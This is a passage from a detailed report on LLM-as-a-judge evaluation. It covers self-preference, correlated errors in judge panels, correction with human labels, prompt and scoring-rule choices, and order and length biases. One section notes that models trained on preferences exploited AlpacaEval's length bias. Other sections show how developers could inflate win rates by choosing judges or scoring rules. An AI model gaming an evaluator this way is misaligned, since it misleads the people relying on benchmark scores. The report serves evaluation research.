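Han and Kim also checked whether the judges tended to contradict the voters on the same battles. In 2,351 battles, none of the three cheap judges called a tie. All three contradicted the voter in 15.8% of these battles, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. The judges may share a bias, but noise in the votes could also explain the difference.

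Suppose 70% of users would prefer the first answer and all three judges choose it. Arena records only one vote per battle, and that vote has a 30% chance of coming from the minority. If it does, all three verdicts count as disagreements, even though the judges sided with most users. A bias shared by the judges could also make all three disagree with the recorded vote. Collecting several votes per battle could separate the two explanations, because biased judges would disagree with most of the voters.

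Two of Han and Kim's later checks suggest that noise plays a substantial part. All three judges disagreed with the voter less often in pairings where one model was clearly more popular. When the votes in each pairing were added up, which averages out much of the noise, all three judges picked the wrong winner in only one pairing.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, or those of related models, beyond what their quality warrants. An early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), found that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could to some extent tell their own writing from that of people and other models. Among the models fine-tuned for the study, those that recognised their own text better also favoured it more.

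In September 2026 the Arena team published *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, for which twelve models judged 1,460 English-language battles from that year. The team reports that LLM judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than humans did. This is a relative increase, so a model whose answers voters chose 40% of the time would choose them itself 68% of the time. Most of the judges also favoured answers from sibling models, according to Han and Kim. The judges agreed with one another far more often than with the voter. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time, though some of that gap may be noise because each battle had only one vote.

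A comparison with human votes cannot show how much of a model's preference for itself is undeserved. A strong model that always picks its own answer over a much weaker model's may be right every time, and voters may overlook errors that the judge notices. Researchers therefore need an independent measure of which answer is better. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a panel of other language models. Researchers can also use tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding.

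With such a measure, researchers can split a judge's choices by whether its own answer deserved to win. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, write the bias as

$$\text{bias} = (1-a)\,u - a\,(1-v)$$

Here $a$ is the share of prompts on which the judge's own answer is really better, $u$ is how often it picks its own answer when that answer is worse, and $v$ is how often it does so when that answer is better. Suppose a judge's answers are better on 70% of prompts, and it picks its own answer on 90% of those prompts and on 40% of the rest. It then picks its own answer 75% of the time, 5 points more than it should. The overall bias is small because the judge also rejects some of its own better answers.

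Roytburg and colleagues argue that even the 40% in this example may have little to do with self-preference. The comparisons a model should lose are mostly on prompts it finds hard, and a judge that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which answer is right. It may then choose almost at random and so often pick its own answer. To test this, they replaced the judge's losing answer with another model's losing answer to the same prompt. If the judge picks the replacement just as often, it isn't favouring itself.

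They applied this control to four earlier experiments, covering 16 models and nine datasets. On average, such uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. On AlpacaEval's prompts, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, chose its own worse answer 49.8% of the time, but it chose other models' worse answers just as often. More of the effect remained for larger models. Qwen2.5-32B chose its own worse answer only 22.3% of the time, but this was 11.9 percentage points higher than its rate for another model's worse answer. A panel of three language models had decided which answers to these open-ended prompts were worse, so some of the "worse" answers may have been better.

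Yang and colleagues measured self-preference on answers of roughly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded every answer out of ten. Two answers counted as equal if their average grades were within a quarter of a point. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74% of pairs. When it judged equal pairs written by others, it chose an arbitrarily designated answer both times in 43%. Its self-preference was the difference, 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite bias, at −23 points. Eight of the 20 models significantly favoured their own answers, and nine significantly disfavoured them.

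These figures depend on GPT-5 and Gemini correctly identifying answers of equal quality. When three experts grouped some of the closest cases by quality, their groupings matched the automatic classification for 80% of pairs. The baseline also leaves in one effect that Yang and colleagues meant to remove. Their formula counts each pair of other models' answers in both directions, so the baseline reflects only how often the judge makes the same choice when the order changes. A judge that favours short answers and also writes them would still score as self-preferring, even if it couldn't identify its own answers. The cause matters little to someone reading a win rate, because the judge's own model benefits either way.

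The company that made a judge is a poor predictor of which models the judge will favour. In Han and Kim's data, Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured models from their own companies more than voters did, but Haiku disfavoured Anthropic's models and Luna showed no clear preference for OpenAI's.

### Can a panel cancel the bias?

The case for a panel is that different judges make different mistakes, so a majority vote should outvote them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far this holds. Nine models from seven companies judged 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, where the better answer is known. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth

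$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. With independent errors, nine judges would be worth nine. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.44, which made them worth about two. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 2.3.

The panel was right on 92.7% of the pairs. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached 99.5%, and the best single judge reached 95.5%. Kohli also had the panel label whether one sentence follows from another, a task with 100 human labels per item. On that task, the panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% predicted for independent judges.

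Using judges from different companies did little to help. On the sentence task, the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors each combined judges from two companies. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each company, the panel's effective size fell from 2.2 to 1.9 votes, because the best judges tended to fail on the same difficult items. Panels of people did better, with roughly four to six effective votes from ten, although Kohli estimated this by sampling from pooled labels rather than following individual people.

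A panel can still protect a developer from picking a bad judge. By Kohli's error rates, the average judge on the sentence task was right 67.5% of the time and the panel 72.0%, about the same as the best judge. The majority vote of Han and Kim's five judges did a worse job of ranking the models than Haiku or Flash-Lite, but a far better job than Luna. A panel is therefore a reasonable choice for a developer who lacks the human labels needed to find out which judge is best.

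Averaging judges cancels their biases only when those biases run in opposite directions. Luna rated Google's models 11 points lower than human voters did, and Flash-Lite rated them 16 points higher, so averaging the two nearly removes the bias. But all five judges rated Mistral's and Alibaba's models lower than voters did, by an average of 12 points for each company, so averaging any combination of these judges would still have left a bias against both.

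Two studies report more favourable results for panels, but both have limits. *Decentralized Arena* (2026), in which 66 models judge one another, reports a correlation with human judgements of up to 97%, though closely matched models could still be in the wrong order. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues trained a system on human labels to predict which of ten judges would be reliable on each item, and gave those judges more weight. The system matched human scores better than single judges or fixed panels did. They tested it on summaries and document-based answers, so it may work less well on open-ended chat, and it needs human labels for training.

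### Correcting a judge with human labels

A developer who can afford some human labels can use them to estimate the judge's bias and subtract it. Suppose an LLM judge gives model A a 58% win rate on 5,000 prompts. On another 500 prompts, human raters prefer A 53% of the time and the judge picks A 58% of the time. The judge overstates A's win rate by 5 points on those prompts, so the corrected estimate is 53%.

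The correction removes the bias on average, but it can only partly reduce the number of human labels needed. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of this kind can cut that number by more than half. This limit matters most for new models, which may well be better than any available judge. In their experiments on MT-Bench and a multiple-choice test, reductions of more than half were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

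This follows from their variance formula, in which even unlimited LLM verdicts save at most a share $\rho^2$ of the human labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. Saving half the labels therefore requires a correlation of at least 0.71. Kappa equals this correlation when there are two possible outcomes and the judge picks each as often as the humans do. Han and Kim's kappas of 0.05 to 0.30 thus suggest savings of about 9% or less, though the ties make this a rough comparison.

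Scores from a judge with a high agreement rate still need correction. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge who agrees with the true verdict 85% of the time can overstate or understate a model's score by up to 15 points. If it overstates one model's score and understates the other's, it can reverse a true gap of up to 30 points. Guaranteeing the right order for models 2 points apart would require an agreement rate above 99%. This is the worst case, and errors that affect both models equally would leave their order unchanged. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that a correction may fit one model better than another, which makes comparing two models riskier than scoring one.

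Collecting more verdicts before correcting the judge's bias can waste money. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested this with a Llama judge and a budget of 120 comparisons, and measured the share of the truly best candidates found. Choosing the comparisons more cleverly raised that share only from 50% to 51%. Correcting the bias alone raised it to 61%, and doing both raised it to 82%.

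### What a developer gains by choosing the judge last

Han and Kim's data can be used to estimate how much a developer gains by trying all five judges and reporting the most flattering one. For each company, they compared the judges' scores with human votes in battles where exactly one of the two models came from that company. The table shows the differences in percentage points of win rate. The gain is the most favourable judge's figure minus the average of all five, since the average is what the developer could expect from picking one judge at random in advance.

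| Company whose models are judged | Average judge vs. voters | Most favourable judge vs. voters | Gain from choosing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +4.1 | +24.5 (GPT-6 Luna) | 20.4 |
| OpenAI | +2.7 | +12.5 (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) | 9.8 |
| Alibaba | −12.0 | −3.2 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 8.8 |
| Google | +6.8 | +15.5 (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) | 8.7 |
| Mistral | −12.2 | −6.6 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 5.6 |

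Every company would gain more than 3.4 points, the amount a developer would gain by luck alone from reporting the best of ten independent 500-prompt comparisons. The gain for Anthropic's models depends heavily on Luna, but it would still be 11 points without it. Mistral and Alibaba would gain most by reporting the human votes instead of an LLM judge's.

A rule against companies using their own models as judges would hardly limit this choice. Of the five companies, only Google would get its best result with its own model as the judge. The judge that most favours Anthropic's models comes from OpenAI, so Anthropic could truthfully say that a competitor's model had picked the winners.

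A developer can better defend its choice of judge if it bases that choice on agreement with human labels for other companies' models, before running any judge on its own models. It can also publish the results from every judge it tried. For Anthropic's models, those results would have ranged from 11 points below the human votes to almost 25 points above them.

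## How much do the judge's instructions and the scoring rule matter?

After choosing the prompts, the opponent and the judge, a developer still has to write the judge's instructions and decide how to turn its verdicts into a score. Some of these choices barely affect the win rate, but others shift it by several points or change which model wins, even though the answers are the same.

The most detailed evidence on instructions comes from Yorke, who in October 2026 gave one LLM judge eight sets of instructions and ran each set at least twice. The repeats matter because a judge's verdicts can change even with the same instructions.

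### Eight setups for one judge

Yorke used 500 technical prompts from Arena-Hard 2.0, about half on coding and half on mathematics, and kept the same answers throughout. GPT-4.1 mini was the candidate, o3-mini the baseline and GPT-4.1 the judge.

Arena-Hard's standard instructions tell the judge to write its own answer first, look for mistakes in the two models' answers, and consider how helpful, relevant, concise and creative they are. The judge then explains its reasoning and gives a verdict on Arena-Hard's five-point scale. Yorke varied these instructions in three ways. Half of the setups told the judge to put accuracy first, so that a correct answer should beat a more helpful one with errors. Half asked for the verdict alone. Half added a sentence saying that the prompt came from a coding-assistance task, which was true only of the coding prompts.

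All 17 runs (two per setup, plus a third for the standard one) used the same fixed version of GPT-4.1 on a single day. Yorke set the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, to zero.

Yorke numbered the five possible verdicts from −2 to 2, with positive values favouring GPT-4.1 mini, and averaged the verdicts from the two answer orders for each prompt. The score is $50 + 25\bar{s}$, where $\bar{s}$ is the mean over all prompts, so 50 is an even match. Each prompt also counts as a win if its average is positive, a loss if it is negative and a tie if it is zero.

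| Setup | Score | Ties | Outcomes that differ from the standard setup | Outcomes that change on an unchanged rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.5 | 18.5% | – | 21.2% |
| Coding description | 53.9 | 18.2% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| Accuracy first | 53.0 | 21.1% | 26.9% | 19.3% |
| Accuracy first, coding description | 53.1 | 19.3% | 28.2% | 19.3% |
| Verdict only | 49.4 | 43.5% | 41.6% | 5.6% |
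| Verdict only, coding description | 49.9 | 41.0% | 37.7% | 7.0% |
| Accuracy first, verdict only | 49.5 | 52.7% | 46.6% | 2.0% |
| All three changes | 49.7 | 50.6% | 44.3% | 3.4% |

### What changes when nothing changes

The three runs of the standard setup scored within about a point of each other (52.8, 54.0 and 53.5), but an average of 21.2% of prompts changed outcome between any two of them. This is the setup's test–retest disagreement, the share of prompts whose outcome changes when the same judge setup is rerun. Only 26% of prompts kept the same outcome across all 17 runs.

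The score moved so little because most of the changes cancelled out. Of the 105 prompts whose results changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini. If each change is equally likely to go either way, the typical imbalance is about $\sqrt{105}$, or 10 prompts. Most changes were between a win and a tie, and a tie counts as half a win, so an imbalance of 10 would move an ordinary win rate on 500 prompts by about 1 point. With 5,000 prompts and the same rate of change, the win rate would typically move by 0.3 points.

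Close calls changed most often. A rerun changed 43% of the prompts that the judge had tied, but only about 5% of those on which its average preference was at least 1.5 in either direction. Yorke chose two models that score close to 50% against each other, so 21.2% is probably higher than for most pairs. Ayyagari (2026) reran four other judge setups and found much lower rates, from 0.13% to 9.7%. Scores also seem steadier when one model is clearly better. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, judged GPT-3.5 Turbo three times against a much stronger baseline, and its score stayed between 22.8 and 23.1.

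One point can still change a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard. Yorke scored the three standard runs by Arena-Hard's own method, alongside its published results for 27 other models. GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th, because several of its neighbours were within about two points of one another. A developer who ran the benchmark three times and published the best result could have claimed seventh place without changing the model, the answers or the instructions.

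Individual verdicts are much less reliable than the score. One prompt asked for a program and supplied three worked examples, so Yorke could test both answers. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three examples and o3-mini's passed them all. The standard setup nevertheless gave GPT-4.1 mini a decisive win in May 2026, and a repeat in August reversed the verdict. This is a single case, but developers who illustrate a launch with prompts their model won should check that it wins again in a rerun.

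### Criteria and output format

Some outcomes change when the same setup is rerun, so a comparison between two setups has to allow for this test–retest disagreement. Yorke subtracts the average of the two setups' test–retest disagreement rates. With the accuracy-first criteria, 26.9% of outcomes differed from the standard setup's. Reruns alone would account for about 20.3%, which leaves 6.7 points attributable to the new criteria. The score fell by only 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.9 to +0.9. The new criteria therefore changed many verdicts without favoring either model much.

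The coding description had even less effect. It raised the score by 0.5 points, and the share of outcomes it changed was 3.8 points higher than reruns would produce. The extra changes were mainly on the mathematics prompts, where the description was false.

Asking the judge for a verdict without reasoning lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score by 4.09 points, with an interval from −5.7 to −2.5. Compared with the standard setup, 31.4% of prompts became ties, 6.2% stopped being ties and 4.0% switched from one winner to the other. Extra ties pull a score towards 50, and all four verdict-only setups ended within 0.7 points of it. The four setups with reasoning put GPT-4.1 mini 3 to 4 points above 50. GPT-4.1 mini's developer could therefore report a small win from the same 500 pairs of answers that a rival could use to report that the two models were level.

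The verdict-only setups were also the most repeatable, with a test–retest disagreement of 2% to 7%. Repeatability alone doesn't make them better, since a judge that always called a tie would be perfectly repeatable but useless. Yorke had no human labels to show which setup was most accurate. The verdict-only instructions also left out writing a reference answer and correcting errors, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause of the drop in the score.

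These results cover one pair of models and one main judge. The accuracy-first criteria might well change the score more if one model were more accurate and the other more pleasant to read.

### Wording, detail and rating scales

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten judge models. The judges rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, and marked 600 answers to difficult exam questions as correct or incorrect, with the correct answers provided. The study did not test pairwise comparisons.

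More detailed marking instructions hardly changed the judges' accuracy, which averaged 96.5%, but they changed the kind of mistakes the judges made. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81% of errors with brief instructions and 52% with long ones. As in Yorke's experiment, the effect was largest in doubtful cases. Changing the level of detail altered 2.5% of all verdicts on average, but 17.5% of those on the 47 most ambiguous answers.

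A stricter judge is stricter with both models, so strictness may not change the win rate, but it will if one model makes more of the mistakes that only a strict judge catches. Strictness has more effect on scores for single answers, such as MT-Bench's grades out of ten, because no comparison with a rival's answer offsets it. Changing only the rating scale moved the judges' average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. A scale from −3 to 3 caused most of this shift, probably because the judges read zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint.

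Vaugrante and Hagendorff also found that reducing the judges' reasoning effort affected neither accuracy nor strictness. This seems to conflict with Yorke's result, but Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges still did some reasoning before answering. GPT-4.1 does no hidden reasoning, so asking it for the verdict alone removed the reasoning entirely. Deciding which of two open-ended answers is better may also take more thought than checking an answer against a known solution.

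In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested wording more directly. Two small OpenAI models judged ten pairs of answers under two sets of instructions with the same meaning, 20 times each. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. Treating those 20 as independent gives a 95% interval of 9% to 49% for this 25% rate, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because both judges saw the same ten questions. One version also added step-by-step instructions, so more than the wording differed. The experiment shows that small changes in instructions can alter verdicts on closely matched answers, but ten questions are too few to estimate the effect on a win rate.

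The full study of 29 questions also gives some idea of how much temperature matters. At the default temperature, about 14% of each judge's verdicts differed from its majority verdict on the same question. Setting the temperature to zero reduced this to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. Yagubyan attributes the remaining inconsistency to technical details such as how the provider's servers batch requests and round numbers.

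### Five verdicts, four headlines

Once the verdicts are in, the developer can change the headline without running anything again. Suppose a judge compares models A and B on 100 prompts and returns these verdicts:

| A much better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 38 | 18 | 20 | 16 |

A wins 46 comparisons and loses 36. Four common scoring rules give four different results.

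| Scoring rule | Calculation | A's result |
|---|---|---|
| Ties count as half a win | (46 + 9) / 100 | 55% |
| Ties dropped | 46 / 82 | 56% |
| "Wins or ties" | (46 + 18) / 100 | 64% |
| Strong preferences count three times | (24 + 38 + 9) / 148 | 48% |

All four rules are in use in some form. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), where people vote on browser games built by AI, counts a tie as half a win, as does Arena. *Model Rankings*, a leaderboard from the research institute MPI-SWS, leaves ties out. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) compares AI agents' freelance work with a professional's. Its headline figure is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good, so a tie counts as a full win, but its Elo scores count a tie as half a win. Arena-Hard gives strong preferences triple weight.

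Dropping ties always widens the lead but never changes the winner. If $w$ is the win rate with ties counted as half and $t$ is the share of ties, the win rate without ties is

$$w_{\text{dropped}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{w - \tfrac{1}{2}}{1-t}$$

Dropping ties instead of counting each as half a win changes the win rate little when ties are rare. But according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 18.7% of Arena votes were ties and another 17.0% were "both are bad". At that rate, a 54% win rate becomes 56.2% when the analyst drops both kinds of vote.

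Of the four rules, "wins or ties" gives each model its highest score. In the example, A wins or ties 64% of the time and B 54%, so both developers could report a figure above 50%.

### What does a tie mean?

Counting a tie as half a win treats it as evidence that the two models are equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) doubted this and tested it in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, using three sets of Arena battles, 30% to 40% of which were draws. They went through the battles in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating them. Skipping the updates for draws slightly improved the predictions, even though draws were still among the results to be predicted. With Bradley–Terry ratings on battles between search tools, for example, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping updates for the same number of randomly chosen battles didn't help.

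Draws depended more on the prompt than on how close the models' ratings were. Draws were about a third more likely on the easiest prompts and on those with the most objective answers. A strong model and a weak one can both name the capital of France, so a draw on that prompt shows little about whether they are equally capable.

This supports dropping ties when the aim is to rank models by ability. But a customer deciding whether to pay for a better model has a reason to keep ties, because they show how often the choice makes no difference. Reporting the share of ties next to the win rate would serve both purposes.

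The tie rule can also make unchanged models appear to converge. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* tracked Arena votes on fixed versions of models. Between January and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by 1.9 percentage points a month because voters had become harder to please. The stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed at about 66.5%. If non-decisive votes count as half a win, a model with that share drops from a 61.6% win rate to 59.2% when decisive votes fall from 70% to 56% of the total. If non-decisive votes are dropped, its win rate stays at 66.5%.

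### Should a big win count for more?

Li and colleagues designed Arena-Hard to penalise large losses more heavily than an ordinary win rate does, and found that this helps to separate models. In the example, the triple weight changes the winner because A wins more often but B wins by more. Which model is better for a user depends on whether they care more about frequent small improvements or about avoiding bad answers.

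Weighting makes the result noisier, because a few strong verdicts account for much of the total. For the 100 prompts above, the standard error rises from 4.5 to 5.6 points. Weighting also makes the result depend on how readily the judge uses the strong labels. Li and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus was more reluctant than GPT-4 Turbo to call an answer "significantly better". If a judge picked the same winners as in the example but called every win slight, A would score 55% instead of 48%.

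In Yorke's experiment, the weights made little difference to the comparisons between setups, and Arena-Hard's triple weight led to the same conclusions. Arena-Hard's complete scoring method may matter more. It gave GPT-4.1 mini 48.0%, a narrow loss, on the May run of the standard setup, while Yorke's simpler score for the October runs was about 53.5. The complete method also adjusts for style and includes results for 27 other models, and the runs were five months apart, so the weights may explain only a small part of this gap.

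When a judge returns a probability or a numerical score, the developer has to decide whether to round it. If a judge gives model A a 55% preference on every prompt, A's win rate is 55% when the developer averages the preferences and 100% when the developer counts each one as a win. Xu and colleagues got more accurate rankings from averaging without rounding than from rounding every preference to a win or a loss, or from treating preferences between 47.5% and 52.5% as ties.

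Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, measured how much rounding each verdict to a win, tie or loss distorts the gaps between models. Eight LLM judges scored answers from 55 models on Arena prompts. With rounded verdicts, the judges' rankings correlated with the human one at 0.87 to 0.98, but the models' ratings were off by an average of 28 to 63 Elo points, depending on the judge. Near an even match, that is about 4 to 9 percentage points of win rate. The ratings tended to be too high for strong models and too low for weak ones. Replacing the rounded verdicts with estimated win probabilities reduced the average error to 18 Elo points. A developer with the stronger model can therefore exaggerate its lead by rounding the verdicts.

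### How much room this leaves a developer

A developer who tried all eight of Yorke's setups and published the highest score would gain 2.4 points over the average setup. Almost all of that gain comes from the output format. Among the four setups with reasoning, the best is only 0.5 points above their average, about as much as the score varies between identical runs. Choosing the most favourable of Han and Kim's five judges added at least 5.6 points.

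The scoring rule can matter more than the instructions when there are many ties or when one model's wins are more decisive. Researchers can try every rule on the same verdicts without rerunning the judge. The scoring rule is also the easiest choice for an outsider to check, because readers can apply whichever rule they prefer if the developer publishes the number of verdicts under each label.

Readers can't work out in the same way how different instructions would have changed the judge's verdicts. Yorke recommends that evaluators who rely on individual verdicts choose a few plausible alternative setups in advance, run each one twice, and report how much the score and the individual outcomes change.

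## How do answer order, length and formatting tilt the verdict, and do the corrections work?

Swapping two answers, lengthening one of them or turning a paragraph into a bulleted list can change a judge's verdict. The standard corrections for these effects date from 2023 and 2024. Judging each pair in both orders removes the advantage an answer gets from its position. The corrections for length and formatting are less reliable, because a longer or better organised answer sometimes deserves to win.

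### Position bias

Suppose a judge with position bias picks the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time. If a developer always shows its own model's answer first, the model will score 60% against an equally good rival. If the judge sees every pair in both orders, the model scores 60% when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, which averages to 50%.

The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes position consistency, which is how stable the verdicts are when the answers are swapped, from preference fairness, which is how far the judge leans towards one position. A judge that contradicts itself on 30% of pairs, but favours the first and second answers equally often, is inconsistent but fair, and it makes the win rate noisier without helping the model shown first.

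*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) measured the consistency of four small open models as judges. Repeating 100 pairs in the same order changed none of their verdicts, so any change after a swap came from the order. Swapping the two answers changed 19 verdicts for Qwen3-4B, 30 for Qwen3-8B, 43 for Llama-3.1-8B and 47 for Qwen3-1.7B.

*BayesJudge* (2026) examined which position LLM judges favored when comparing summaries. The order changed Claude Haiku 4.5's choice in 908 cases. In 794 of these it chose whichever summary came second, and in only one did it choose whichever came first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had just 142 such cases, split more evenly, with 68 for the second position and 38 for the first. Haiku can still be useful as a judge despite its strong lean, since it was among the best matches for the voters in Han and Kim's study, which used both orders.

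Estimates of position bias vary widely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts it at up to 10–15 percentage points, but Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured at most 0.04 for five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) cites research in which the bias depended on the difference in quality between the two answers, but not on the difference in length. It is strongest when the answers are about equally good, so it matters most in close comparisons, where a few points decide the winner.

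### Averaging the two orders or calling a tie

Evaluators who run both orders still have to combine the verdicts. Suppose a judge compares models A and B on 100 prompts. It picks A in both orders on 40 prompts and B in both orders on 30. On the other 30 it picks whichever answer comes first.

| Procedure | A's win rate |
|---|---|
| A always first | 70% |
| A always second | 40% |
| Both orders, averaged | 55% |
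| Both orders, contradictions as ties worth half a win | 55% |
| Both orders, contradictions dropped | 57% |

Averaging and calling a tie give the same win rate here because one win and one loss average to half a win. They can differ when the judge also reports the strength of its preference. If a judge gives A's answer a 90% chance of being better in one order and 40% in the other, averaging credits A with 65% of a win, while the tie rule credits it with 50%. Averaging uses more of the judge's output, but it also lets a strong preference in one order outweigh a weak opposite preference in the other.

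Judging each pair once in a random order, as AlpacaEval does, takes half as many judgments as using both orders. It removes the order bias on average but leaves more noise. With the verdicts above and 500 prompts, the standard error is 2.2 points for a single random order and 1.9 points for both orders.

When one answer is better than the other, neither method fully recovers the win rate a judge would give without position bias. Suppose that without this bias a judge would prefer A's answer 70% of the time on every prompt, and that appearing first adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of winning. If the judge picks the first of two equal answers 60% of the time, averaging both orders gives A 69%. If it picks the first 88% of the time, averaging gives A only 59%. A strongly biased judge therefore makes the gap between two models look smaller, which benefits the developer of the weaker model.

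A statistical model can avoid this shrinkage. *DIAL* (2026) draws on an extension of the Bradley–Terry model from the 1970s that includes the order of presentation:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{logistic}(\xi_A - \xi_B + \beta x)$$

Here $\text{logistic}(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$ are the models' strengths, and $x$ is 1 if A comes first and −1 if it comes second. The analyst estimates $\beta$, the effect of position, together with the strengths, then ranks the models by strength alone. This works only if both orders occur often enough in the data to separate the effect of position from the strengths.

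Human votes can need a correction for answer order, just as language models' judgments do. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported that voters favoured the answer on the left in battles that the site had inserted into ordinary one-model chats. Arena added a term to the Bradley–Terry fit to correct for this preference.

Swapping the answers does not correct bias from other kinds of ordering. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* found that the order of the criteria or score options in a judge's instructions can also bias its verdicts.

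### Why longer answers win, and how developers can use this

A longer answer is more likely to contain what the reader wanted. But as Arena noted in July 2026, a long response with many facts may also seem comprehensive and win a vote while introducing errors. LLM judges may have learned the same preference for longer answers, because developers train language models partly on human ratings.

A line in the system prompt is the simplest way to exploit the judge's preference for longer answers. Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo either to answer "with as much detail as possible" or to be as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information. On AlpacaEval, its win rate against its own standard answers was 64.3% when told to be detailed and 22.9% when told to be concise.

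Training can have the same effect without any instruction. A developer might generate several answers to each prompt, let an LLM judge choose the best, and train the model to write more like the chosen ones. If the judge slightly favours longer answers, the model's answers can grow longer with each round of training, even if the developer didn't intend it.

AlpacaEval's creators originally left length uncorrected because human raters in their data had similar preferences. Dubois and colleagues say that once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, models exploited its biases in ways that human raters would probably not have rewarded. When they corrected for length, the models that fell furthest were open ones trained on preferences. That fits the idea that the developers of those models had benefited from the bias, but it doesn't show that they meant to.

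Not every judge prefers longer answers, so a developer can't assume that padding will help. Soumik had judges compare answers with expanded versions and scored a preference for the longer answer as positive. Llama and two Gemini models scored between 0.24 and 0.44, GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards concise answers at −0.12. The task may matter as well. In Fronset's *Judge Length Bias Flips Direction Between Similar Tasks*, judges' picks were shorter than the rejected answers on 17 of 22 content tasks and longer on five. The data come from a company that sells model recommendations, and they are observational, so the shorter answers may have won because better models wrote them.

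### Length control on AlpacaEval

Length control estimates what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long. Dubois and colleagues fit a regression that predicts the probability $q$ that the judge prefers candidate $m$ to baseline $b$ on instruction $x$:

$$q = \text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\big(\tfrac{L_m - L_b}{s}\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

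- $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the general difference in strength between the two models.
- $L_m - L_b$ is the difference in length between their answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, so each further increase in length counts for less.
- $\phi_{m,b}$ is the estimated effect of length on the judge's preference in this pairing.
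- $\gamma_x$ is how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ is how much that difficulty changes the gap between the models.

The analyst then sets the length term to zero and averages the predictions over all instructions:

$$w^{LC} = 100 \cdot \text{mean}_x\big[\text{logistic}\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

Suppose the candidate's answer to an instruction is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, so that the tanh is 0.76. Suppose also that the model term is −0.2, $\phi$ is 0.8 and the instruction term is zero. The regression then predicts a 60% chance that the candidate wins. The correction removes the length term, which lowers the prediction to 45% and makes the baseline the likelier winner.

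The next table shows how much the correction reduced the effect of asking for detail. Each cell gives the win rate when the model was told to be concise, then the win rate when it was told to give detail.

| Model | Ordinary win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 64.3 | 41.9 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 24.6 | 23.0 → 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 24.4 | 18.2 → 30.3 |
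| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 23.2 | 21.6 → 33.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 12.8 | 15.8 → 22.0 |

The correction worked well for GPT-4 Turbo and almost perfectly for Mixtral. For the older GPT-4 it reduced the range only from 13.8 points to 12.2, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo the range grew slightly. The remaining difference may reflect quality, if these models' detailed answers were better. Alternatively, the regression may have underestimated the effect of length. These scores can't distinguish between the two explanations.

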